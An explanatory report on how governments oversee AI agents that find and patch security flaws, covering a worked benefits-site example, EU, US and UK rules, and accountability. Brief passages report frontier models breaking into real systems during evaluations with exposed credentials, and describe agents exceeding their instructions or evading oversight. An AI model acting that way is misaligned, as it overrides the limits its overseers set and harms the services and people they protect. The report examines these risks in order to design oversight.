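# Human oversight roles for AI-driven cyber defence of government systems

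## How governments use AI to find and fix security flaws

Government departments run a great deal of software, including benefits websites, tax systems, health records and internal staff tools. Nearly all of it contains mistakes that could let an attacker in, and departments have long used people and scanning tools to look for them. AI systems can now do much of that searching and also write fixes. People still supervise this work, and human oversight in this field means deciding what the AI may examine and change, checking what it produces, and answering for the outcome when a service breaks or an attacker gets through.

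### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. Some are simple coding errors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that others appear only in one combination of a program's many possible states. Configuration flaws can occur even when the code is correct. For example, a storage system with the wrong access setting will show its files to strangers. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes spending two weeks using them to look for configuration flaws in its own cloud systems.

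A finding is a suspected vulnerability that a tool or a person has reported but nobody has confirmed. A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. A mitigation makes a vulnerability harder to exploit without removing it, which gives defenders time to fix it. CERT-EU, the cyber-security team of the European Union's institutions, gives several examples in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, including temporary access restrictions and web application firewalls, which block suspicious requests before they reach a website. A defence agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out several steps of finding or fixing vulnerabilities by itself.

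### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Many flaws stayed hidden for years because looking for them took scarce experts a long time. AI has made the search faster and cheaper. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest in which seven teams' AI systems found 54 vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code in four hours. CERT-EU put the cost at about $152 per task. By autumn 2026 AI was also helping with routine maintenance. The volunteers and companies behind the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Governments were by then using such tools on their own code, most visibly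 in two UK pilots. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports that the pilots produced 1,352 findings across 18 departments.

Attackers have these tools too. Google's figures, cited by CERT-EU, put the average time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its first use in an attack at 63 days in 2018 and minus seven days in the 2026 edition, so attacks now typically begin before a patch exists. Evidence that AI itself was driving attacks came later. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported a record rate of patching but no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, which exploited familiar weaknesses and often used cheap open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Two OpenAI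 models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, then beat the hardest simulated network that AISI had built for testing attacks (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). Since June, US civilian agencies have had three days to fix the most serious vulnerabilities (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). The people who supervise this work therefore have more to check in less time.

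### One flaw in seven steps

Suppose a benefits website lets claimants read letters about their claims, and each letter's number appears in the page address. The site checks that visitors have logged in, but not that the letter belongs to them. Anyone with an account can change the number and read a stranger's medical assessment. Nobody in the department knows about this flaw yet. Finding and fixing it takes seven steps: authorising the scan, discovering the flaw, validating it, ranking it, writing the patch, testing the patch, and releasing and checking it.

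People make almost all the decisions involved in authorising the scan. They have to decide which code the AI may read, whose model will read it, and whether the agent may touch the running website or only a copy. The NCSC has advised organisations to ask first what they want to achieve and whether AI is the best way to do it, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. In the short term, adoption will largely mean using the leading AI firms' tools, according to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, so most organisations will end up sending code to an outside company. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which led the first UK pilot, explains in *When AI Leaves the Lab* that published code has already been scrutinised before publication, so departments can share it with little further review. If the benefits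 website's code is not public, its system owner, the official responsible for running the service, needs to decide whether a supplier may see it.

Governments also need to decide which systems the agent can reach. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A test copy of the website, filled with invented claimants, is safer for the agent to work on than the live site, but only if the copy has no route to the live network and contains no working passwords.

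In discovery, the agent looks for flaws. Governments automated part of this work before the current models arrived. The UK's Vulnerability Monitoring Service continuously checks public bodies' internet-facing systems for known weaknesses (The Record, *After years of government cyber trouble, UK turns to automated scanning*). The flaw in the letters page is not a known weakness. Each line of the code may look ordinary because the flaw is a missing check, and finding it takes some understanding of what the website is for. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that AI models could connect a service's business rules with its technical detail and trace a vulnerability from one service into another, which traditional scanners cannot do. CERT-EU built a system with a separate agent for each class of vulnerability and a shared store of discoveries. In such a system, one agent might find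 that letter numbers run in sequence, and another that the server never compares the letter's owner with the visitor. People decide where the agents look first and how much they may spend, and a careless choice wastes money on code that hardly matters.

AI models can report vulnerabilities that do not exist or misjudge how serious they are, as CERT-EU warned in spring 2026. Validation identifies which findings are real. AI can help with this by having one agent challenge another's reasoning. It can also attempt the attack, for example by logging in as one invented claimant and requesting another's letter. If the letter appears, there is little doubt that the flaw is real. But on the live site the same test would open a real person's medical assessment, and CERT-EU advises organisations to keep a human in the loop for decisions about exploitation. A person also decides when a finding counts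 as confirmed. In the first UK pilot, one team had a member check every line by hand.

Ranking, which together with validation makes up triage, puts the confirmed vulnerabilities in order of urgency. An agent can propose the order if it has criteria to apply. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) lists the four criteria in the rules for US federal agencies: whether the affected system faces the public, whether attackers are already known to use the vulnerability, whether they can automate the attack, and whether success would give them partial or complete control. The letters flaw is on a public website, and a short script could run through every number. But no official list of exploited vulnerabilities is likely to include a fault in one department's own code, and the attacker would gain letters but no control of the server. A mechanical ranking might therefore place the flaw in the middle,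 while an official who knows that the letters contain diagnoses and home addresses may well move it to the top.

That official may also want a mitigation while developers prepare the patch. A firewall rule could block any account that requests many letters in quick succession. Switching off the letters page would be more certain, but then claimants could not read decisions that they have limited time to appeal. An agent can set out these options, but the people who run the service should decide which harm to risk.

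Defence agents can also write the patch. For each confirmed finding, the system that CERT-EU built generates one and can open a merge request, a formal proposal to change the main code. Repairing the cause is the difficult part. CSET warns against the mistake of "patch the exploit", which blocks one way of attacking a flaw but leaves the flaw in place. On the benefits website, a poor patch would replace the running numbers with long random ones. The agent's own attack would then fail, but anyone who found a letter's address in a library computer's browsing history could still log in with a different account and open the letter. A good patch checks that the visitor is the letter's owner everywhere the site delivers letters, including the print view and the mobile app. A developer who knows the service reads the proposed change and decides whether to accept it.

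Testing has to show that the patch closes the flaw and that everything else still works. An agent can repeat the attack and write new tests, though CSET points out that the lack of a successful exploit does not prove the system is secure. It also does not show what the patch has broken. Suppose the new check admits only the claimant named on the letter. The patch would shut out relatives and carers who legally act for claimants unable to manage their own affairs, and the tests would miss this unless somebody had included a carer's account. A person decides whether the tests are good enough to justify release, and it helps if they have met the users.

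The last step is releasing the patch and checking the result. CSET describes AI models that generate fixes and apply them directly in the automated pipelines developers use to build and deliver software. An agent with the right permissions could put the patch on the live site unaided, but people decide whether to grant those permissions. They also decide when to release the patch and whether to roll it back, which returns the system to its previous state and restores the flaw. After release, someone confirms that the patch has reached every server and looks for signs that an attacker exploited the flaw before it was fixed. An agent can search months of access records for accounts that requested one letter number after another. If it finds one, officials have to decide what to tell the claimants and the data protection regulator.

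### Two forms of supervision

A person can supervise a defence agent in two ways. Under approval before action, the agent must wait for someone to agree to each thing it does. Under supervision within set limits, a person decides in advance what the agent may do, watches it and can intervene. Security staff often call the first "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop", but they use both phrases loosely, so it helps to ask which arrangement they mean.

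On the benefits website, approval before action would require the agent to ask a person before each attempt to open a letter. Supervision within set limits might let the agent try anything overnight on the test copy, which would have invented claimants and a cap on spending. The person on duty would then hold stop authority, the power to halt the agent at once without asking anyone else.

Waiting for a person to approve an action is slow, and the queue grows quickly. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre observed that agents generate candidate findings far faster than people can validate them. Attackers need only one working exploit, as CERT-EU notes, and have no review queue or quality control to slow them down, whereas defenders have to get every repair right. There is also a risk that a reviewer with hundreds of requests to clear will start approving them without reading them.

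An agent working within set limits doesn't have to wait for approval, but it can make a mistake before anybody sees it. Set limits therefore suit actions that staff can undo. A bad experiment on a test copy wastes an hour of somebody's time, whereas a bad release on the live site could stop people from making claims. A department can use different forms of oversight for the seven steps, and it could reasonably let an agent search within limits while requiring approval for every release.

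### Authority and accountability

Authority is the power to make a decision, and accountability is the duty to answer for it. One person may hold both, but in a large department they often sit with different people. The engineer on night duty may have the authority to take the benefits website offline, while a senior official has to explain the decision the next morning. After a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November 2026, the department took online services down as a precaution. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) recounts how the Prime Minister and the Work and Pensions Secretary then answered for the incident in Parliament.

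A department can give a defence agent permission to release a patch, but it cannot hold the agent accountable, because nobody can discipline it or summon it before a committee. A person therefore has to answer for everything the agent may do alone, which is only fair if that person could have refused or restricted the action. The risk owner is the official with authority to accept a security risk for the organisation. If the patch for the letters page has to wait a month and the risk owner agrees to the delay, they will answer for what happens in that month. This would be unfair to an official who had no power to hurry the patch or close the page, because someone else would have made the choice.

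### What is different about public bodies

Companies face many of the same decisions, but their customers can usually go elsewhere, while benefits claimants cannot. An overcautious supervisor who closes a public service can hurt the same people an attacker would. When the Department for Work and Pensions took its systems offline, people could not make new claims or update existing ones online, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026). Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, came back online on 2 December after six days, while pensions and disability payments services were still offline, according to the timeline in Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*. Payments continued throughout, Martin notes, so the harm fell mainly on people whose circumstances had just changed.

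Old systems add to the risk. In the summary of *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for longstanding weaknesses in UK organisations that AI can now uncover. Essential services depend on such systems. Ministers acknowledged in the UK government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* that ransomware attacks on local councils have disabled social care systems and left frontline workers without the information they need to protect vulnerable people. The staff who understood an old system may have retired, and there may be no realistic copy to test on. An agent can write a patch in minutes, but the department may have nobody who can tell whether the patch is safe.

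Officials also have to explain their decisions in settings where companies seldom do. A parliamentary committee can ask who approved the change that locked carers out of the benefits website. A claimant who lost money because of the change may be able to take the department to court, where a judge will want to know who made the decision and why. The department can answer only if it chose the decision-maker in advance and recorded the decision when it was made.

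## Which human oversight rules apply

A public body needs to know which laws govern human oversight before it lets an AI system patch its software. Most of these laws depend on what a system is for or who runs it, so two departments with the same defence agent may have different duties. The safest method is to read the official text, confirm that it includes the latest amendments, and check when each duty begins, because even official summaries can mislead. For example, a footnote in the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes AI systems used in critical infrastructure as high-risk, but the law covers only those that act as safety components.

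An engineer who watches an AI agent patch a tax authority's live website would have a different legal position in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom. In this example, the agent defends a portal where people file returns and pay what they owe. It reads the portal's code, writes patches and tests them on a copy. At night, it also installs minor patches on the live site, within limits the system owner has set, while the engineer watches.

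### What the EU's AI Act requires

The detailed human oversight rules in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 covers how providers design these systems, and Article 26 covers how deployers use them. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A public authority can be either under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. A tax authority that buys an agent is a deployer, while one that builds an agent for its own use is probably both.

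Under Article 14, the provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which incorporates amendments up to 27 July 2026, lists what the system must enable its supervisors to do. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits well enough to notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, decide not to use the system, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar control that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

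That last requirement is harder to meet for a patching agent than for a system that only gives advice. Suppose the tax portal runs on ten servers and the engineer stops the agent after it has patched four. Taxpayers would get different versions of the portal depending on which server handled their request, and a half-finished return might be lost if they moved from one version to the other. Halting safely would mean finishing the installation or rolling back the four servers, and the provider would have to build in a way to do this.

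Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not require a person to approve each action, so supervising a system that acts within set limits could satisfy it. The article's only two-person rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A tax authority may want two people to check its riskiest patches, but Article 14 wouldn't require it.

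The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A night engineer who could see the agent misbehaving but had to wake a manager before stopping it would probably lack the necessary authority. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the regulator.

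Article 26 also requires deployers to keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. A dispute over a tax penalty can easily last longer, so the authority would be wise to keep the logs longer too. Public authorities, in particular, may not use a high-risk system that should be in the EU's database but isn't.

### Whether a patching agent is high-risk

These rules bind the tax authority only if its agent is high-risk. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Protecting a tax portal is ordinary administration, so this exclusion is unlikely to cover the agent, even if an intelligence agency uses the same model elsewhere.

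The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can become high-risk. The first covers regulated products that need an outside safety assessment and AI used as a safety component in them. The second covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act. A tax portal isn't a regulated product, so only Annex III could apply. Annex III includes AI that assesses eligibility for public benefits, but repairing a government website is a different purpose. The closest entry is the one on critical infrastructure.

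A system has to meet two conditions to fall under that entry, which is why *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls it "a narrow gateway". The system must be for managing or operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It must also be a safety component of that infrastructure. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to a list in another EU directive for the meaning of "critical digital infrastructure". The list includes data centres, cloud services and the domain name system, while public administration is in a separate category. The tax portal therefore fails the first condition, although the cloud platform it runs on might meet it.

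To count as high-risk, an agent that patches the cloud platform would still have to be a safety component. Under the definition as the EU amended it in July 2026, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Under Recital 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as an example of a high-risk system, and one that monitors an energy grid's networks for intruders as an example of a system that is not high-risk.

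An agent that only looks for flaws in the tax portal is therefore outside the high-risk rules, and one that also patches them almost certainly is too. The answer is less certain for an agent that patches the software controlling a water supply. The European Commission's energy grid example involves a tool that alerts security staff and runs independently of the systems that control the grid. A patching agent changes the control software itself, and a bad patch could leave a pump running when it should stop. In another Commission example, an AI system decides where to spray farm chemicals. The Commission counts it as a safety component, even if its purpose is efficiency, because people nearby could be hurt if it fails to allow for them. The same reasoning arguably covers the water patch. Recital 55 could be cited against this reading, but the EU's Court of Justice has long held that a recital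 cannot override the article it accompanies.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A water utility or cloud provider should therefore take legal advice before letting an agent patch anything with a physical effect.

Adding a human supervisor does not change the classification, because the test depends largely on the system's purpose. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* that a system with a listed purpose remains high-risk even if a person intervenes. Likewise, an agent that patches the tax portal without supervision is no more likely to be high-risk than one that needs approval for every patch.

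### What already applies in the EU

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. According to the amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected.

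One duty in the AI Act does apply to the tax authority's agent now. Article 4 covers every provider and deployer, whatever the risk level. It used to require them to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, but since the amendments of July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development. Training the night engineer in how the agent fails would be a sensible way to comply, but the Act leaves the content of the training to the employer.

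Cybersecurity law places a heavier duty on senior managers. The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (NIS2, 2022) sets minimum security requirements for important organisations, whether or not they use AI. It covers central government bodies of any size as "essential entities", and each country decides whether to include local government. It excludes bodies that work in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement, and its definition of public administration leaves out courts, parliaments and central banks. A tax authority is normally covered, but one that also investigates tax crime should check how its country applies the law enforcement exclusion.

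Article 20 of NIS2 (*The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*) requires an organisation's management body to approve its cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Managers can be liable if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures. They must also take training, which Luxembourg's regulator, ILR, says should enable them to assess the organisation's security practices. These duties apply to managers through national law, and in July 2026 the European Commission was still urging member states to transpose the directive. Article 20 also preserves national rules on the liability of public servants and of elected or appointed officials, so a tax commissioner may face less personal risk than the head of a power company.

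The measures that managers approve must cover vulnerability handling. If the agent handles a large share of the tax portal's vulnerabilities, the management body should know and should approve the limits on what the agent may do. But NIS2 has no rule on who approves an individual patch or who can stop the agent. The Commission's action plan hasn't filled this gap. It calls for faster patching and for testing AI tools in controlled environments before anyone uses them in sensitive ones, but, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* (2026) points out, it adds no new law.

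### United States

Federal agencies have no equivalent of the AI Act. Their main oversight rules are in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's office. OMB replaces such memoranda fairly often, so an agency should check that this one is still current. The memorandum binds agencies, but members of the public generally cannot enforce it in court.

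The memorandum has stricter requirements for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the system's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and access to important government services. This test is based on effects, so it could cover a defensive tool that the EU's purpose-based test leaves out.

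It isn't clear whether the tax agent meets this test. If it only proposes patches and a developer reviews each one before release, the agency could argue that the developer's judgement is the principal basis for the action. That argument is much weaker when the agent installs a patch by itself at night. A bad patch could stop people from filing returns, which is a significant effect on access to a government service. But the agency could argue that minor patches rarely have such an effect and that staff can reverse them within minutes. A careful agency would record its reasoning for each kind of action the agent may take, rather than classify the whole system at once, because the answer may differ between actions.

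If the use is high-impact, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. It must train the people who operate the system and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. It must also seek feedback from users and the public, and give people affected by the system's decisions a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice after deciding in writing that following it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. An urgent patch might justify such a waiver. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt.

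M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of national security systems, which have separate rules. These are mainly classified networks and systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. The exclusion depends on the system rather than the department that runs it, so the memorandum may well still apply to AI on a defence department's ordinary public website.

The President added to these instructions on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 30 days to act on most of its provisions for defending government systems. The order required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian agencies, to issue directives to speed up their defence. One such directive, BOD 26-04, set the three-day deadline for the most serious vulnerabilities.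 The order also required CISA to expand programmes that improve AI-enabled defensive tools, and to help agencies, local authorities and small operators such as rural hospitals obtain them.

The order also directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the National Security Agency, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning so that participants do not interfere with each other. It also finds and validates vulnerabilities, and helps decide which to fix first and how to distribute patches. The US tax agency is part of the Treasury, so its portal would be an obvious candidate for this help.

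The order contains no rules on how people should supervise AI-driven cyber defence. It does not specify who may authorise an AI system to scan a government network, whether a person must approve a patch, or who can halt an agent that goes wrong. If the clearinghouse distributed a faulty patch and the tax portal failed, nothing in the order would help determine whether the clearinghouse or the tax agency was accountable. The order does expand a hiring scheme for cybersecurity specialists, which might supply some supervisors. It also requires agencies to act consistently with existing law, so it doesn't displace the duties in M-25-21. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) summarises the order section by section and likewise lists no supervision requirement.

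### United Kingdom

The UK has no general law on human oversight of AI. Its most direct statement is in the AI Playbook for the UK Government, which the Government Digital Service published in February 2025. The fourth of the playbook's ten principles is that departments should have meaningful human control at the right stages. Under the playbook, people should validate high-risk decisions that AI influences, and departments should monitor the system and plan how to intervene. Where a person can't check each output in time, control should come from thorough testing before launch and regular checks afterwards.

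A UK tax authority could apply this principle by requiring a person to approve any patch that changes how the portal calculates tax or checks identity. It could let the agent install routine patches at night if staff had tested the arrangement and an engineer could stop it. This would be a reasonable reading of the playbook. Because the playbook is guidance, a department would not break the law simply by ignoring it, but might have to explain itself to auditors or a parliamentary committee.

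Data protection law is binding, but it concerns decisions about people. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's rules on automated decisions. They apply when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and no person was meaningfully involved. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and arrange for a human to intervene if they ask. The rules are stricter where the decision relies on sensitive information such as health data.

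Patching the portal is not normally a decision about a particular person, but a mitigation might be. Suppose the agent locks an account on the evening of the filing deadline because it is behaving like an attacker's. If the account belongs to an accountant filing dozens of returns, the clients may receive penalties. Locking it could then be an automated decision with a significant effect, and the accountant would need a quick way to reach someone with the power to unlock it. The authority should separate actions that affect the whole portal from those that single out a person, and design human review for the second group from the start. EU data protection law has a comparable rule, so a tax authority in the EU should do the same.

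The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may add to these duties. It would strengthen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and drinking water, and extend them to more IT suppliers. The UK's AI minister told Parliament that the Bill was going through the House of Lords on 12 October (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The government was considering changes to cover AI-related cyber risks and loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) uses "loss of control" to mean an autonomous system evading human oversight. Ministers were also considering how organisations should identify and report near misses, which might include a patching agent being stopped as it tried to exceed its limits.

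None of those additions was in force at that point, and the main duties in the Bill as introduced did not apply to central government departments. Ministers said they would hold departments to equivalent standards through government policy. The Bill may still affect the tax portal indirectly, because a company that manages the portal's servers could have duties of its own. Meanwhile, the government is moving ahead with the tools. Narayan announced an urgent extension of the programme that grew out of the two pilots, which covered 548 code repositories, and said it would address weaknesses in the highest-risk systems.

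### Whether to extend formal duties to defensive tools

The argument for extending oversight duties is that defence agents can now do the kind of damage the duties exist to prevent. The exemption in recital 55 makes sense for a tool that warns an analyst about an intruder, but an agent that installs patches can take a tax portal offline on filing day. Narayan also warned that the risk of agents exceeding their instructions is growing as people use them more widely and with less oversight. A department under pressure to patch within days may be tempted to skip precautions that are only guidance, particularly when careful supervision slows the work and the accidents it prevents are hard to see.

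Opponents of an extension worry mainly about speed, since attackers don't have to assess or register their tools. The European Commission warns that AI's ability to find vulnerabilities is improving faster than its ability to fix them, which favours attackers. Besides human oversight, high-risk status under the AI Act would require the provider to show that the system complied before putting it into service, and might require this again after a substantial modification. Security teams often want to switch to a newer model, and an assessment could delay the switch during an attack. Human oversight also helps only if the people doing it catch errors. Because NIS2 already makes senior managers responsible for security, critics can argue that a second set of duties would mostly produce paperwork.

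The objection about speed is strongest against assessment and registration, and weaker against the kind of oversight Article 14 describes. A trained supervisor, a working stop button, a tested rollback and good logs take time to set up, but they add little time to each patch. Approval before every action would add much more, but neither Article 14 nor M-25-21 requires it in all cases. A law could therefore require those four basic safeguards for any agent that can change a live public service, and leave out the heavier procedures of the high-risk regime. Tools that only read code could remain exempt.

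Even this narrower duty would be hard for small organisations to meet. A local council with one security engineer cannot have a trained supervisor awake every night. It would have to share supervisors with other councils or let the agent install patches only during working hours, which would leave known flaws open for longer. Any new law would need to allow for such arrangements, or the councils with the weakest defences would be the slowest to use the tools.

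### The rules for the tax portal

The table shows which rules apply to a tax authority whose agent patches its portal and installs minor patches at night. The UK entries reflect the Bill as it stood on 12 October 2026.

| | Binding | Guidance or policy | Where no rule reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | NIS2 Article 20, through national law: managers approve and oversee security measures. AI Act Article 4: measures to support staff AI literacy. Articles 14 and 26 would bind only if the agent were high-risk, from December 2027 at the earliest. | The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems and its 2026 action plan | Who approves, stops or reverses a patch by an agent that is not high-risk |
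| US | M-25-21: oversight, testing and training if the use is high-impact. CISA's directives: deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities. | Voluntary cooperation between companies and the clearinghouse | Specific supervision duties for a patching agent that is not high-impact. Executive Order 14409 adds none. |
| UK | Data protection law: safeguards when the agent alone takes a significant decision about a person | The AI Playbook's principle of meaningful human control | Who supervises patches that affect the whole portal. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was not yet law. |

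## Deciding who answers for the outcome

Few of these rules specify who is accountable when an AI-written patch shuts people out of a public service. A defence agent has to fit into the chains of accountability that public bodies already have for security failures, but it fits awkwardly because those chains are based on the assumption that a person made every important decision.

### The chain in the UK

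In a British department, the chain of accountability leads up to the accounting officer, usually the permanent secretary or, in an agency, the chief executive. This official answers to Parliament for the organisation's use of public money. The Government Cyber Action Plan, which the UK government published in January 2026, also makes accounting officers personally accountable for their organisation's cyber risk. Ministers admitted in the plan that responsibilities for this risk were unclear at every level of government. The person at the top is still easy to identify, because HM Treasury publishes a list of accounting officers by name.

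Under the plan, accounting officers decide how much risk the organisation will tolerate, make sure its controls work, and appoint a board member who understands cyber security. They also appoint a security lead, usually called the chief information security officer (CISO), and a chief digital and information officer to run technology. Both report regularly to the board. Accounting officers' responsibilities grew again in April 2026, when HM Treasury's *Reforms to spending control and accountability framework* (2026) moved more of the responsibility for sound spending from the Treasury to departments. Fewer outsiders may therefore check a department's decision to buy a defence agent.

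The plan's chapter on accountability gives no duties to system owners. This is a serious gap, because the system owner of a benefits website is the person most likely to know that carers log in on behalf of claimants. Each department therefore has to define these duties itself. A sensible division would let the system owner decide on changes to the service, with advice from the CISO on the danger of attack. They will sometimes disagree about whether an outage or a breach is the greater concern, and the risk owner then has to choose. Under the plan, accounting officers own their organisation's cyber risk, but in a large department they would need to delegate all but the most serious decisions.

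The Government Cyber Unit, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), sits above the departments. It manages risks too large or complex for one organisation on behalf of DSIT's permanent secretary, who is the Government Technology Risk Owner. The permanent secretary also chairs a group that holds accounting officers to account for the risks they manage locally.

A defence agent makes central and local risk harder to separate. The plan gives the widespread adoption of new technologies such as generative AI as an example of central risk, and misconfigured technology as an example of local risk. If twenty departments share an agent and it misconfigures one department's website, the failure fits both descriptions. The two permanent secretaries could each reasonably hold the other responsible unless they had agreed beforehand who controlled the agent's settings.

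### The chain in the United States

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) is the main US law on federal information security. *Federal agency responsibilities*, the part of the U.S. Code that contains FISMA's central duties, makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information and systems, including those that contractors run. The protection must match the harm that a failure could cause.

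The agency head must delegate to the chief information officer the authority to ensure compliance. The chief information officer, who reports directly to the head under another section of the U.S. Code, then designates a senior information security officer, usually called the CISO. FISMA requires the CISO to have professional qualifications and to treat information security as their primary duty. It also requires senior programme officials, such as the official in charge of a benefits programme, to secure the systems that support their own work rather than leave everything to the CISO.

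The authorizing official, the nearest US equivalent of the risk owner, accepts the risk that remains. FISMA does not specify who does this, but under the *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* from NIST, the federal standards institute, a senior official must determine whether the risk of operating a system is acceptable. *CA-6 Authorization*, which reproduces NIST's detailed wording, requires the official to authorise the system before it starts operating and to explicitly accept the risk to the organisation, individuals and the nation. An earlier version, in Tenable's *Security Authorization*, also requires authorizing officials to be federal employees. A supplier can advise that a risk is tolerable, but it can't accept the risk for the government.

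An authorisation describes a system as it stood when the official signed. If an agent patches the system every night, after some months the official may have accepted the risk of software that has since been replaced. Because agencies choose how often to update their authorisations, the official could authorise the agent's limits along with the system, and reconsider the authorisation whenever the limits or the underlying model changed.

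### Why blame falls on the nearest person

When an automated system fails, the public often blames its human operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator instead protects the technology's reputation, by taking the blame for an outcome they had little control over.

Her first example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much water was left in a crucial tank, so the operators judged from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Early headlines blamed human error, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged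 pipe that started the trouble and had chosen to keep the reactor running.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, shows how a system's design can determine in advance who is blamed. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall in the four minutes before the aircraft hit the sea. Airbus already knew that these sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish points out that, by certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be said to have failed.

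A department could easily create the same problem. Suppose a reviewer must approve everything the agent releases, but gets only two minutes and a summary written by the agent. Whenever a bad patch went out, the log would show that a human had approved it.

Elish studies a handful of famous accidents and how the press, mostly American, covered them. These cases show that blame can be misplaced, but not how often it is. She also discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer rather than the operators. By the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had spent months on the causes and had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. If timing makes that much difference, a department should be able to establish who decided what within a day or two of an outage, before the engineer who was on shift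 gets the blame.

### Why someone must still answer

The usual reply is that somebody has to be named as responsible anyway, because if responsibility is spread over everyone who trained, bought, configured and watched an agent, each of them can blame the others. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called this "the problem of many hands". Elish also accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, but she objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error, and seldom the designer's or the manager's.

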